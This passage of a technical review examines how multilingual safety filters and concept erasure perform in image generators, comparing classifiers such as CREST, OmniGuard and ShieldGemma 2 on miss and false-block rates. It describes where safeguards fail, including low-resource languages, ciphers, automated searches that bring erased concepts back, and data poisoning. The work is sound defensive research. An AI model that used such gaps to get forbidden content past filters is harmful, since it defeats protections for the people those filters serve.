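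Newer classifiers list more languages. Qwen3Guard reports coverage of 119, though *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that multilingual training data for such filters are still mostly machine-translated English. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores by language for an NVIDIA classifier trained on 12 languages. On PolyGuard's test prompts, its F1 score was 85 in English and lowest in Thai, at 78. On another test, LinguaSafe, it scored 72 in both Vietnamese and Russian, which were not among the 12, and 69 in Korean, which was. Its base model, Gemma 3, had already learned from text in more than 140 languages, which probably mattered more here than labelled examples in each one.

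Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same classifier on the same test set. Singh and colleagues report 90 for Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX, while *SingGuard* (2026) reports 52 for the same classifier in its "loose" setting. RTP-LX rates toxicity on a scale, so researchers must choose the rating at which text counts as harmful, and that choice may explain part of the difference. *SingGuard* also found that several filters had high precision in other languages only because they flagged too little.

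### One region

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a filter for English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese. They collected 29,604 English prompts, of which 18,846 were harmless, 8,959 were forbidden and 1,799 were forbidden requests disguised to get past safeguards. They used Google Translate to translate all of them into the other nine languages. They built the filter on SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter language model for the region.

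SEALGuard was trained on 5% of the data and tested on 90%, with all translations of a prompt kept in the same part. It caught 97.2% of the forbidden prompts with a precision of 98.9%. These figures imply that it wrongly blocked about 1,050 of the 169,433 harmless prompts, or 0.6%. Without the extra training, SeaLLM, the model it is built on, caught only 15% of the forbidden prompts, so the ability to process the languages was not enough.

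The test was probably too easy. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, while the forbidden ones came from other datasets, so a classifier could score well by learning how the collections differ in style. The classifier reached these results after training on only about 1,480 English prompts and their translations, and a model a fifth of the size did almost as well. A fairer test would include harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a surgical illustration.

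Shan and colleagues plot F1 by language without giving the numbers. SEALGuard beat the other filters in all ten languages, but the paper gives no false block rate for any language.

### From 13 languages to 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to avoid collecting data in most languages at all. Their classifier uses XLM-R, an older language model trained on text in 100 languages, and comes in two sizes. The larger has 560 million parameters. They built and used it as follows:

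1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages and ran every sentence through XLM-R. Averaging the numbers for a sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words) gave one vector per sentence, *e*.
2. For each language, they averaged the *N* sentence vectors into a single point, *μ* = (1/*N*) Σ *e*ᵢ.
3. A standard clustering method, k-means, sorted the 100 points into eight groups. Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala fell into one group, for example, and Spanish and Galician into another.
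4. From each group they picked one to three well-resourced languages, 13 in all.
5. They translated about 30,000 labelled English training examples into the other 12 languages, copying the labels.
6. They trained XLM-R and a small added output layer on all 13 languages together.
7. To classify a new prompt, XLM-R turns it into a vector, the output layer turns that into two probabilities, and the larger one decides whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe".

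A Galician prompt goes through the same last step as a Spanish one, although the classifier had no labelled Galician examples.

For this to work, XLM-R must have learned enough of the language to represent the prompt's meaning. Harmful Galician sentences must also fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary as their Spanish translations, even after training changes XLM-R's parameters. Grouping languages by their averages does not guarantee this. The distance between two language averages depends only on the average of the differences between each sentence's vector and its translation's. Large differences in opposite directions cancel out, so two languages can have the same average even if many sentences are far from their translations.

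MuLan's image generator failed entirely outside English with some encoders, including XLM-R. CREST can succeed with the same model because it trains the whole encoder in 13 languages, and because a yes-or-no decision tolerates more misalignment than generating an image does.

CREST's main results suggest almost no loss of performance in languages it was not trained on. Averaged over six test sets, the larger version had an F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 such languages. Icelandic had the lowest score. Bansal and Mishra attribute this to its complex word forms, which XLM-R splits into many fragments.

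However, four of the six test sets contain only forbidden prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. Separating the two kinds of test set gives a different picture:

| Test sets | English | Average of 11 untrained languages | Icelandic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with forbidden prompts only | 88.7 | 88.4 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| Two that also contain harmless prompts | 81.7 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 74.2 |

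On the forbidden prompts, CREST did about as well in the untrained languages as in English. On sets that also included harmless prompts, it scored about four points lower on average than in English, and more than seven points lower in Thai. Most likely, it blocks more harmless prompts in the untrained languages. On one of the mixed sets, its Thai score was 68.6, barely above the 67 a classifier would get by flagging every prompt in a test split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts. Bansal and Mishra do not report false block rates, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

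Further experiments give some support to grouping languages. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 on six languages from Hindi's group, 3.6 points more than one trained only on Chinese. Training on both languages added another 1.4 points, less than the gain from choosing Hindi over Chinese. In the group that includes Chinese, the Chinese version led by only 0.8 points, and training on both added a further 1.5. Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, which would have shown how much the clustering contributes.

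A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese, while one trained on translated Assamese examples scored 84.7. On Sindhi, the Hindi classifier did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi. Translating the training data into every language may therefore help little where the classifier already covers a close relative. Results varied more for *IndicGuard* (2026), a newer classifier for Indian languages, which scored from 76 to 91 when it judged chatbot answers in languages it had not been trained on.

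### What translated examples leave out

A bad translation can leave a sentence with the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues found a request about hot-wiring a car that had been mistranslated as one about warming a car. If used as a training example, the translation would still be labeled "harmful" and would teach the classifier to block people asking about cold engines. Such errors are more common in some languages than others. For PolyGuard, GPT-4o rated 9% of one translation model's Chinese prompts as bad, compared with 3% of its Spanish ones.

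A moderate number of translation errors in the training data may do little damage, though. When Kumar and colleagues removed the low-quality translations, one version of PolyGuard got worse on most test sets and another improved.

Missing vocabulary is probably more serious. Translation software mostly produces standard written language, so a classifier trained on its output gets few examples of local slang, regional forms or code-mixing. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that neither PolyGuard nor CultureGuard directly studied regional Bangla or Bangla mixed with English. On code-mixed prompts, the larger Qwen-based PolyGuard scored 88.6, down from 94.1 on the English versions. CREST scored 92.5 on code-mixed prompts from the same source, but Bansal and Mishra treated all of them as forbidden, so a tendency to flag unfamiliar text would have raised its score.

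Translated test sets leave out the same things as translated training data, so they can make a classifier look better than it is. Bansal and Mishra also tested the larger CREST on culturally specific harmful questions that they describe as naturally collected. Its F1 score was 56.8, which means it caught only about 40% of the questions, since all of them were harmful.

### Conversations and image prompts

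PolyGuard, SEALGuard and CREST were all trained on text written for chatbots. A chatbot request often states what the user wants to do, while an image prompt describes what should be visible, often as a list of subjects, lighting and camera terms. To make their harmless test prompts realistic, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn each photo caption into a dense, comma-separated list of keywords under 60 words long. A classifier trained on questions and instructions may be worse at recognising a forbidden scene in such a list.

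Prompt length may also be a problem for PolyGuard. Google's moderation service beat it on the multilingual XSafety prompts, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that this was because those prompts are short and PolyGuard was trained on longer text. No results on image prompts have been published for any of the three classifiers, so it is unknown how much accuracy they would lose on them. The loss may be smaller for multimodal models, whose users often ask for pictures in ordinary sentences.

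A filter made for an image generator can still be trained on text that is unlike image prompts. *SafeGen* (Dang, Nguyen and Pham, 2025) describes an English–Vietnamese prompt filter built from about 830,000 texts, including Vietnamese fake news and legal documents and English toxic comments. Legal documents are poor examples of harmless image prompts, and abusive comments are rarely requests for pictures. The filter had an F1 score of 81, but the paper gives no separate figures for the two languages.

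*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, seems to be the only 2026 work that trains separate classifiers on image prompts in more than one language, and it covers only English and Chinese. A vision model wrote prompts in both languages for pictures from the internet, so neither set was translated from the other. The researchers trained two small multilingual classifiers on these prompts to grade sexual and gory content and to recognise five protected cartoon characters. The better one assigned the correct grade for sexual content to 90.7% of test prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones, compared with 13.1% for the other. These results combine English and Chinese, so they don't show whether the classifiers work equally well in both.

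No published classifier appears to have been trained on image prompts in the dozens of languages that some generators can follow. PLACES let students write prompts in whatever language they preferred, and developers could collect suitable data the same way. They would still need to label the prompts, because PLACES records whether the pictures were harmful, not whether the prompts were.

### When the generator changes

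A separate classifier has its own encoder, so it keeps working when a developer replaces the generator's encoder, but it may no longer cover enough languages. In the test by Leng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 could not follow the Chinese prompts, while Janus Pro could follow some of them. A service that switched from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to Janus Pro would then need a filter that worked in Chinese.

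When a generator gains languages, the developer must test the classifier in them and retrain it where it does badly. If the classifier's base model never learned a language, examples in related languages may not be enough, and the developer may need a new base model. CREST's base model, XLM-R, limits it to 100 languages, for example, while MuLan's developers report that their adapter lets image generators follow prompts in more than 110.

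Keeping the classifier separate from the generator also has advantages. One classifier can serve several generators, including closed ones whose internal representations a company cannot access. Developers can test it on prompts without making pictures, and replace it without changing the generator. They can also set a different threshold for each language, accepting more false blocks where the classifier misses too many harmful prompts. The classifier adds little delay. NVIDIA's took about 33 milliseconds on average to judge text against a custom policy, while the five image generators in *InGuard* took roughly 5 to 28 seconds per picture, though on different hardware.

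A classifier that works with several generators can be less accurate than one trained for a single generator. *InGuard* also tested classifiers that read the output of the generator's own text encoder. They wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 6.6% of harmless prompts, fewer than either separate classifier, but the researchers had to train one for each generator, whereas the separate classifiers worked with all five.

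## Can the safeguard be built into the generator?

A separate classifier can fall behind when a developer replaces the generator's text encoder. A filter placed after the encoder might keep up, because it uses the same numbers as the image model. If the encoder gives a Hindi request nearly the same numbers as its English translation, the image model can draw it, and a filter trained on English examples has a good chance of recognising it. If the encoder's output for the Hindi isn't usable, the filter will miss the request, but the image model can't draw it either. The miss rate *m* would then be high only where *c*, the share of requests the generator can draw, is low. Filter coverage should grow with capability coverage, without anyone collecting examples in each new language.

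A developer can also change the image model itself so that it no longer draws forbidden content. If the developer uses English prompts to make that change, it too works in other languages only if the encoder handles them the same way as English.

### Distance from known forbidden prompts

The simplest filter of this kind stores the encodings of known forbidden prompts and blocks any new prompt that lands too close to one of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, write the rule as

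*F*(*p*) = discard if *S*(*f*(*p*), *f*(*p*\*)) < *τ* for at least one *p*\* in *P*; otherwise allow

where *p* is the user's prompt, *f* is the text encoder, *P* is the stored set and *τ* is the threshold. They call *S* a similarity measure, but the rule works only if *S* is a distance, with small values for prompts that are close in meaning.

This rule is fragile because a small change in wording can move a forbidden request just past the threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* therefore compares each prompt with groups of forbidden and harmless examples. A small added network reshapes the encodings to pull the two groups apart, and the filter then measures how close a new prompt is to its nearest neighbours in each. The system also edits the harmful part of the picture instead of blocking all of it, so a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged still gets a picture.

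The method's target is prompts that somebody has altered to get past a filter, but comparing a prompt with both kinds of example should also help with languages. Suppose that writing a prompt in Hindi instead of English adds a shift *d* to its encoding *h*. Let *u* be the nearest forbidden example and *v* the nearest harmless one, both in English. The squared distance to *u* becomes

‖*h* + *d* − *u*‖² = ‖*h* − *u*‖² + 2*d* · (*h* − *u*) + ‖*d*‖²

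If the shift is large, the last term usually pushes the prompt outside the threshold, whatever the prompt means, and the simple rule lets it through. A filter that checks whether the prompt is closer to the forbidden example *u* than to the harmless example *v* uses the difference between two squared distances. The ‖*d*‖² terms cancel, so the shift changes this difference only by 2*d* · (*v* − *u*). A large shift therefore has little effect on the comparison unless it runs from *u* towards *v*. Real shifts vary from prompt to prompt, so the choice of *u* and *v* may change too, and the benefit would be smaller than the algebra suggests.

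### OmniGuard

Verma and colleagues developed OmniGuard, the most thorough attempt to build a multilingual filter from a model's own representations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own representation of the prompt, and languages agree more closely in some layers than in others. To find the best layer, they defined a "Universality Score":

*U* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ cos(*E*(*e*ᵢ), *E*(*l*ᵢ)) − (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(*E*(*e*ᵢ), *E*(*l*ⱼ))

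Here *e*ᵢ is an English sentence, *l*ᵢ is its translation, and *E* averages the layer's numbers over all the tokens in a sentence. The first term measures how similar translations are, and the second how similar unrelated sentences are. Without the subtraction, a layer that gave every sentence almost the same numbers would score high.

The researchers calculated *U* for Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, using 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers (artificial encodings of English). The average for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. They then translated 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful. Without changing Llama itself, they trained a small neural network to classify the representations from layer 57, using 29 of the natural languages and eight of the ciphers.

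On four test sets, the classifier was right 64.4% of the time with layer 10, 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75 and 59.1% with the last layer. A filter that uses only the encodings sent to the image model may therefore miss the layer where languages agree best, because developers choose which layers to send based on picture quality. For the image generator FLUX.2, for example, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists a setting that selects which encoder layers supply the prompt's representation.

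According to the paper's summary, OmniGuard was 11.57% more accurate than the strongest rival in the multilingual tests. That figure matches its average lead over PolyGuard, in percentage points, across 13 test sets, seven of which include ciphers. On the six sets without ciphers, the lead was 3.2 points. PolyGuard was not the strongest rival across all 13 sets, since the stricter version of NVIDIA's AegisGuard trailed OmniGuard by only about five points.

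A breakdown by type of language gives a more useful picture:

| Filter | Accuracy, high-resource languages | Accuracy, low-resource languages | Accuracy, ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, strict version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

OmniGuard did best in low-resource languages, where the coverage gap is hardest to close by other means. In high-resource languages, PolyGuard scored six points higher.

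Some of OmniGuard's advantage may come from flagging more text, whether harmful or harmless. A filter that flagged almost nothing scored close to zero on nine of the 13 test sets, so those nine seem to consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. On those nine, OmniGuard averaged 91% and PolyGuard 73%. On the other four, which also contain harmless text, OmniGuard averaged 73% and PolyGuard 75%.

Verma and colleagues also tested a claim close to the main argument for this design. For each language, they compared OmniGuard's accuracy with Llama's accuracy at judging whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. The two generally rose together, so the filter tended to work better in languages the model understood better. Because this compares languages within one model, it does not show that the filter would keep up after a developer replaced the model and retrained the classifier.

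The design is also fast because the main model has to process the prompt anyway. OmniGuard added 0.04 seconds for a whole test set of several hundred prompts, while the fastest separate filter took 4.85 seconds. But an outside company cannot use it with a closed generator.

Verma and colleagues tested OmniGuard on models that output text, not on image generators. The text encoders in many image generators are far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Sana's has about two billion parameters, and a model of that size may have no layer that represents the same meaning similarly across so many languages.

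### Does harm look alike in every language?

Some image generators have encoders that appear to keep certain languages separate. In *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, a poster for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Kakebayashi and Mori studied data poisoning, in which an attacker adds pictures with false captions to a model's training data. They tested Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL in ten languages. English captions alone corrupted the models' responses to prompts in other languages, often more than their responses to English prompts.

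To find out why, the researchers plotted the encodings of prompts for four harmless subjects, such as a dog and an aeroplane. Most of the languages overlapped, but three that are distant from English formed separate clusters. The generators could still follow many of these prompts, since the researchers had left out any combination of language and subject that the clean models failed to draw. A filter trained on English encodings is most likely to miss harmful prompts when the generator understands a language that forms a separate cluster. The generator can learn to draw from that cluster if its training data includes captions in the language, as AltDiffusion's did, while the filter still has only English examples.

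The plots are weak evidence on their own. They reduce encodings from hundreds of dimensions to two, using a method that preserves neighbours better than distances, so a visible gap does not measure how far apart two languages are. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Kakebayashi and Mori trained Stable Diffusion 2's encoder further on a million samples in each of two of the separate languages. With 100 poisoned samples, the attack's success rate fell from 29.8% to 0.8% in one language and from 24.9% to 1.2% in the other, close to the 0.8% in English. Retraining only the image model lowered the rate only to 15.6% in one of the languages, so the encoder seems to be the main cause. Correcting it should help a filter too, but the developer would have to recalculate every stored encoding and retrain any classifier that used the old ones.

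These prompts described harmless objects. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English test set, then wrote versions that fitted local ways of speaking. The researchers ran the prompts through open chat models with seven to eight billion parameters and measured the models' internal representations.

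They first found the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English by subtracting one average from the other:

*r*(English) = mean(harmful English prompts) − mean(harmless English prompts)

They did the same in each African language, *L*, and calculated how much of the English direction was present there:

retained share = 100 × (*r*(English) · *r*(*L*)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

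A value of 100% means that going from harmless to harmful prompts moves the representation as far along the English harmless-to-harmful direction as it does in English. At 0% there is no shift along that direction, and at negative values the shift is towards the harmless side.

The paper gives figures for three models (Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) in four languages. For the directly translated prompts, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The localised prompts gave similar results.

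With a share this low, a threshold set for English can miss harmful prompts or block harmless ones. Suppose that harmless English prompts average 0 along the English direction, harmful ones average 1, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. In a language that retains 10% of that gap, harmful prompts average only 0.1 more than harmless ones. The filter passes most prompts of both kinds if the averages are 0.2 and 0.3, and blocks most of both if they are 0.6 and 0.7. A separate threshold for that language could in principle fall between the two averages, but ordinary variation between prompts would probably be much larger than the gap.

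A high Universality Score would not rule this out, because a sentence only has to be closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences, and a shared topic could be enough for that. For example, an English request for a violent picture of a street and its Hindi translation may both be close to other sentences about streets, even if the Hindi encoding lacks most of what marks violence in the English one.

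Nor does the image model's success guarantee the filter's, since the two may have learned to use different features of the same numbers.

Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational and note that the models broke words in some of these languages into many fragments, which may distort the measurements. The developers had not specifically trained the models to refuse harmful requests in African languages. Earlier work cited by Oppong and colleagues found a shared refusal direction across languages in which models had received safety training, so a low retained share may be common only where that training is missing.

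OmniGuard's results are consistent with these findings. Its classifier was trained on translated examples in 29 natural languages, using representations from a model about nine times as large and a layer chosen for how similarly it represents different languages. On languages and ciphers left out of its training, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard retrained on the same languages. The two studies suggest that a filter on the generator's representations can work in languages it wasn't trained on, but that training it only on English examples works poorly.

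### Removing a concept from the model

People who run an open generator on their own computers can easily delete its filter. Researchers have therefore tried to alter the model itself so that it cannot produce certain content, an approach they call concept erasure.

Some erasure methods hide a concept more than they remove it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer the model away from a concept when a prompt asks for it from methods that suppress the model's ability to draw it at all. The researchers tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ordinary objects and art styles. After an edit with a method called UCE, the erased concept appeared in 4.4% of pictures from normal prompts, but in 71.2% when the researchers used an automated search for inputs that would bring it back. For STEREO, a more thorough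 method, the figures were 0% and 6.3%, but the edited model also got worse at drawing unrelated subjects. A classifier recognised these subjects in 52.8% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

A translated prompt is a far weaker test than a computer search, but the edit may not have covered it either. If a method redirected only the English word, and the encoder represents the Chinese word differently, a Chinese prompt may still produce the concept.

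Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, tested this with a harmless example. They trained models to draw a dog whenever the prompt asked for a cat. Their method starts with two copies of the generator. One stays frozen, while the other (the student) learns as follows:

1. The student starts from random noise and produces a picture from an English prompt such as "a cat in a garden". The method saves the unfinished picture *x* at each step.
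2. The frozen copy receives the same unfinished pictures with the prompt "a dog in a garden", and calculates what it would do next.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its next step for the cat prompt matches the frozen copy's next step for the dog prompt. It reduces ½‖*μ*(student; *x*, cat) − *μ*(frozen; *x*, dog)‖², added up over all the steps, where *μ* is the next version of the picture.
4. Half of the training prompts are about something unrelated, such as a teapot. For these, both copies get the same prompt, which teaches the student to leave other subjects alone.

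Some older methods train the edited model on unfinished pictures made by the original model. But that model soon produces different ones that it wasn't trained on. OPSD-Erase avoids this problem by training the edited model, called the student, on its own unfinished pictures.

All 1,000 prompts for the cat concept were in English. For the test on Z-Image, an open generator that accepts Chinese, Zheng and colleagues used 100 English prompts that followed the training patterns and 200 other prompts that did not, half of them reworded English prompts and half short Chinese prompts. A vision model then checked each picture for a cat.

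| Version of Z-Image | Cats, familiar English patterns | Cats, new English wording and Chinese combined |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% |
| Edited with an ESD-style method | 14% | 52% |
| Edited with DVE | 20% | 16% |
| Edited with OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0.5% |

The study does not report Chinese results separately, but the combined figures give a range for them. Since half the prompts were Chinese, OPSD-Erase left a cat in at most 1% of the Chinese pictures. For the ESD-style method, the Chinese figure could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. If that method failed as often on reworded English prompts as on familiar ones, the figure would be 90%, so the edit may have had little effect in Chinese. Two methods that perform similarly on familiar English prompts, at 14% and 20%, can differ greatly on prompts in another language.

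Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the Chinese test with unsafe content. With English training prompts, OPSD-Erase cut the share of Z-Image pictures flagged as sexual from 10.6% to 1.1% on a set of real users' prompts. A broader version, covering seven categories such as hate and violence, cut the share of flagged pictures from 12.2% to 4.1%. This version also lowered Z-Image's score on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match harmless prompts, from 61.2 to 55.2. The ESD-style method left 1.3% of pictures flagged but lowered the GenEval score to 14.5.

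Zheng and colleagues argue that common objects are a hard test, because unsafe concepts are rarer in training data and so may be easier to suppress. However, "cat" is easy to translate, with an exact Chinese equivalent that any bilingual encoder should place close to the English word. Requests for violent or hateful pictures may use slang or local references that English training prompts leave out. The result is a good sign for concept erasure across languages, but it covers one object and one additional language.

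Erasure also has limits unrelated to language. Zheng and colleagues did not cover attackers who retrain the model after its release, and they did not test whether the erased concept comes back when a user supplies a picture along with the text.

### FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' commercial generator FLUX.2 pairs an image model with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral, according to the launch post, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025). According to FLUX.2's code page, the open version uses a Mistral model to encode prompts and can use the same model to rewrite them. Black Forest Labs doesn't state on either page whether that model also screens prompts.

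Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filters its training data, trains its models further before release to suppress certain concepts, and supplies filters with its open models. An outside firm, Cinder, tested whether five FLUX.2 models would produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The further training reduced the vulnerabilities Cinder found by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. Black Forest Labs does not name the model behind its filters. It also gives no results by language, so these figures don't show whether the suppression works outside English. The company now lists FLUX 3 Image, rather than FLUX.2, as its current generator.

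If one language model both encoded and screened prompts, the filter would at least have the same vocabulary as the generator. It could still miss harmful requests that the generator understood. Oppong and colleagues found weak harm signals outside English in models including a much smaller version of Mistral's model. In one case, that version wrote a coherent, grammatical answer in Swahili to a harmful request that it should have refused.

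## Does checking the finished image make the prompt's language irrelevant?

An image filter receives the finished picture but not the prompt, which suggests a simple way around uneven language coverage. If the harm is visible in the picture, a forbidden request in Hindi should be no more likely to get past the filter than the same request in English, because both produce much the same picture.

Checking the finished image makes the prompt's language mostly irrelevant for nudity and gore, because the stereotyped details that a language can add rarely decide whether a picture is explicit. This is less true when the harm depends on words drawn inside the picture, a local meaning, or facts that the picture does not contain.

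### How ShieldGemma 2 scores a picture

ShieldGemma 2 is an open image filter that Google built on Gemma 3. It works like the first ShieldGemma, but with a picture in place of the user's text, alongside one written rule, such as a ban on excessive blood and gore. The score again compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" (*Y*) and "No" (*N*), and Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, give the full formula:

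*s* = (*Y*^(1/*T*) + *α*) / (*Y*^(1/*T*) + *N*^(1/*T*) + 2*α*)

The setting *T* controls how extreme the scores are, and *α* pulls them towards 0.5. With *T* = 1 and an illustrative *α* of 0.1, the score is 0.75 if *Y* is 0.8 and *N* is 0.2. If *Y* is 0.08 and *N* is 0.02, the ratio is the same but the score is only 0.6, because the model gave both answers a low probability.

The team tested the filter on about 500 generated pictures for each of three rules. The false block rates here are calculated from the team's reported precision and the share of forbidden pictures in each set.

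| Rule | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content | 10.3% | about 8% |
| Dangerous content | 8.1% | about 9% |
| Violence and gore | 9.6% | about 10% |

The test pictures came from a process designed to probe these rules, so the harmless ones probably resemble forbidden pictures more than ordinary users' pictures do.

Developers can write other rules, but the team trained the filter only for these three. Google warns in its model card that the filter is highly sensitive to how a rule is worded, and says the training was in English only. That limit could matter a great deal when the image contains text in another language, as a poster might, but it matters little for a picture of a wound.

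### Words drawn inside the picture

Many generators can now draw legible signs and captions, so an otherwise harmless picture can contain an insult or a slur. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) had five generators draw offensive words and tested three ways of catching them. A filter trained on unsafe scenes caught between 6% and 16% of the words, depending on the generator, and Stable Diffusion's own filter caught between 27% and 46%. Text-recognition software followed by a toxicity classifier caught 91% of the words drawn by FLUX but 50% of those drawn by SDXL, an older model.

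The toxicity classifier had flagged every one of these words as typed text, so the misses came from how the generator drew the words and how the software read them. For example, the generator may get a letter slightly wrong, so that the software fails to recognise a word that a person still can.

When the words in an image are in another language, the text-recognition software must be able to read the script, and the classifier must cover the language. Suppose text recognition worked as well in Thai as it did on FLUX's pictures (91%), and the classifier caught 46% of toxic text, as PolyGuard did on one Thai set. Together they would catch about 42% (0.91 × 0.46). The result depends on the language of the words in the image, which may differ from the prompt's, as when someone asks in English for a poster in Spanish.

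In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) tested how much a caption's language affects models that judge pictures. They translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, drew them onto the same pictures, and had five large vision-language models judge whether each meme was hate speech. LLaVA OneVision agreed with American annotators on 71% of the memes in English but only 56% in Chinese, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding the caption as typed text raised the Chinese figure to 65%, so much of the problem was that the model had trouble reading the Chinese text in the image. GPT-4o's agreement fell less, from 76% to 71%. Current models probably read Chinese better than either.

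When Malik and colleagues asked a model in Turkish about a picture with harmful words on it, one answer described only a city street with a double-decker bus. The answer was harmless because the model missed the words, but an image filter built on the same model would let the picture through.

Translating the words before judging them may not solve this. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on memes that people had made in six languages, including Arabic and Bengali. Models were worse at detecting hateful memes when given a translated caption with the original picture. Some models were also affected by the language of their instructions. GPT-4o mini did worse on average when its instructions were in the meme's language, because it reacted to individual sensitive words and flagged harmless jokes. An image filter's accuracy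 can therefore depend on language even if the filter never receives the user's prompt.

The hardest cases are images whose harm comes from the combination of a picture and the text on it, and ShieldGemma 2's developers state that these are outside the filter's scope.

### Meanings and facts outside the picture

Crossed fingers are a wish for good luck in the United States but can be offensive in Vietnam, particularly to women. A filter that receives only a picture of the gesture must make the same decision for both countries, and that decision will be wrong in one of them. The filter also needs information about where people will see the picture, which the image may not show.

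Even when the prompt names the country, a model often gets a gesture's meaning wrong. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) had people from the relevant regions rate 288 combinations of gesture and country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. DALL·E 3 refused only 10.7% of requests for gestures that were offensive in the country named in the prompt. GPT-4o, which had to classify the gestures, recognised 87% of the offensive ones but also flagged 58% of the inoffensive ones. Both models are old, but their results show that a system can either allow offensive gestures or flag inoffensive ones.

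Bui and colleagues had at least five people from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China label every meme in their own language. The majority verdicts of two countries agreed on 74% of memes on average, and on 67% for the United States and India. Groups drawn at random from all five countries agreed on 79%, so most of the disagreement was ordinary variation between people. Culture accounted for about five percentage points of the disagreement on average, and for 12 between Americans and Indians.

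Judging whether a meme is hate speech sometimes requires knowledge of a particular event. Only the German annotators judged one meme about New Year in Cologne to be hate speech. Its caption alluded to the night of 31 December 2015, which led to about 1,200 criminal complaints in the city, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and to a dispute over refugee policy. To someone who doesn't know about that night, the caption seems to be about a party.

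Deception is even harder to detect from the image. The same generated picture of a flooded high street is harmless in a novel but deceptive if somebody posts it as news of a flood that never happened. The prompt may name a real town and date or mention a news report, so the prompt filter has a better chance of catching the request if it covers the prompt's language.

### CuRSE-Bench

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested what filters miss when recognising the harm takes local knowledge. All its prompts are in English, so the results concern culture rather than language.

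The researchers compiled 1,452 entries on gestures, symbols and practices that have a harmful meaning in one of six world regions but look ordinary elsewhere. Each entry needed at least two independent sources, such as a legal registry or a catalogue of hate symbols, and the approval of two student researchers, at least one of them a native speaker from the region. A language model then rewrote ordinary harmful prompts as everyday scenes built around these entries and checked the results. Native speakers confirmed that every prompt the researchers kept was harmful in its region. This produced 10,709 culture-specific prompts. The 2,648 controls are harmful prompts left in their original form, so that anyone can recognise the harm.

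The researchers ran a subset of the culture-specific prompts and the controls through five generators. All five used the same prompt filter, which passed 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of the controls. Each generator then applied its built-in image filter. The table gives the share of prompts that passed, with culture-specific prompts first and controls second.

| Generator | Image filter alone | Both filters |
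|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.9% / 96.4% | 97.8% / 90.0% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 97.8% / 97.1% | 96.7% / 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 97.8% / 92.1% | 96.7% / 87.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 95.0% / 91.4% | 94.4% / 83.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 97.2% / 95.0% | 96.1% / 89.3% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the lowest pass rates and the largest difference between the two kinds of prompt. Its filters passed 94.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 83.6% of the controls, which need no local knowledge. Most of the failure is therefore general weakness, as it was in PLACES, and culture accounts for at most the remaining 10.8 points. The difference averages 8.2 points across the five generators and arises mainly at the prompt filter, where the pass rates differ by 6.8 points, compared with an average of 2.9 at the image filters.

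Even that difference may not be entirely cultural. Jang and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion's image filter as "essentially a sexual-content classifier". On an older set of harmful prompts, it let through 93.3% overall but only 35.8% of the sexual ones. Sexual prompts make up about 12% of all the controls in CuRSE-Bench and 6% of the culture-specific prompts. If the subset has a similar mix, the image filter would stop more of the controls simply because more of them are sexual.

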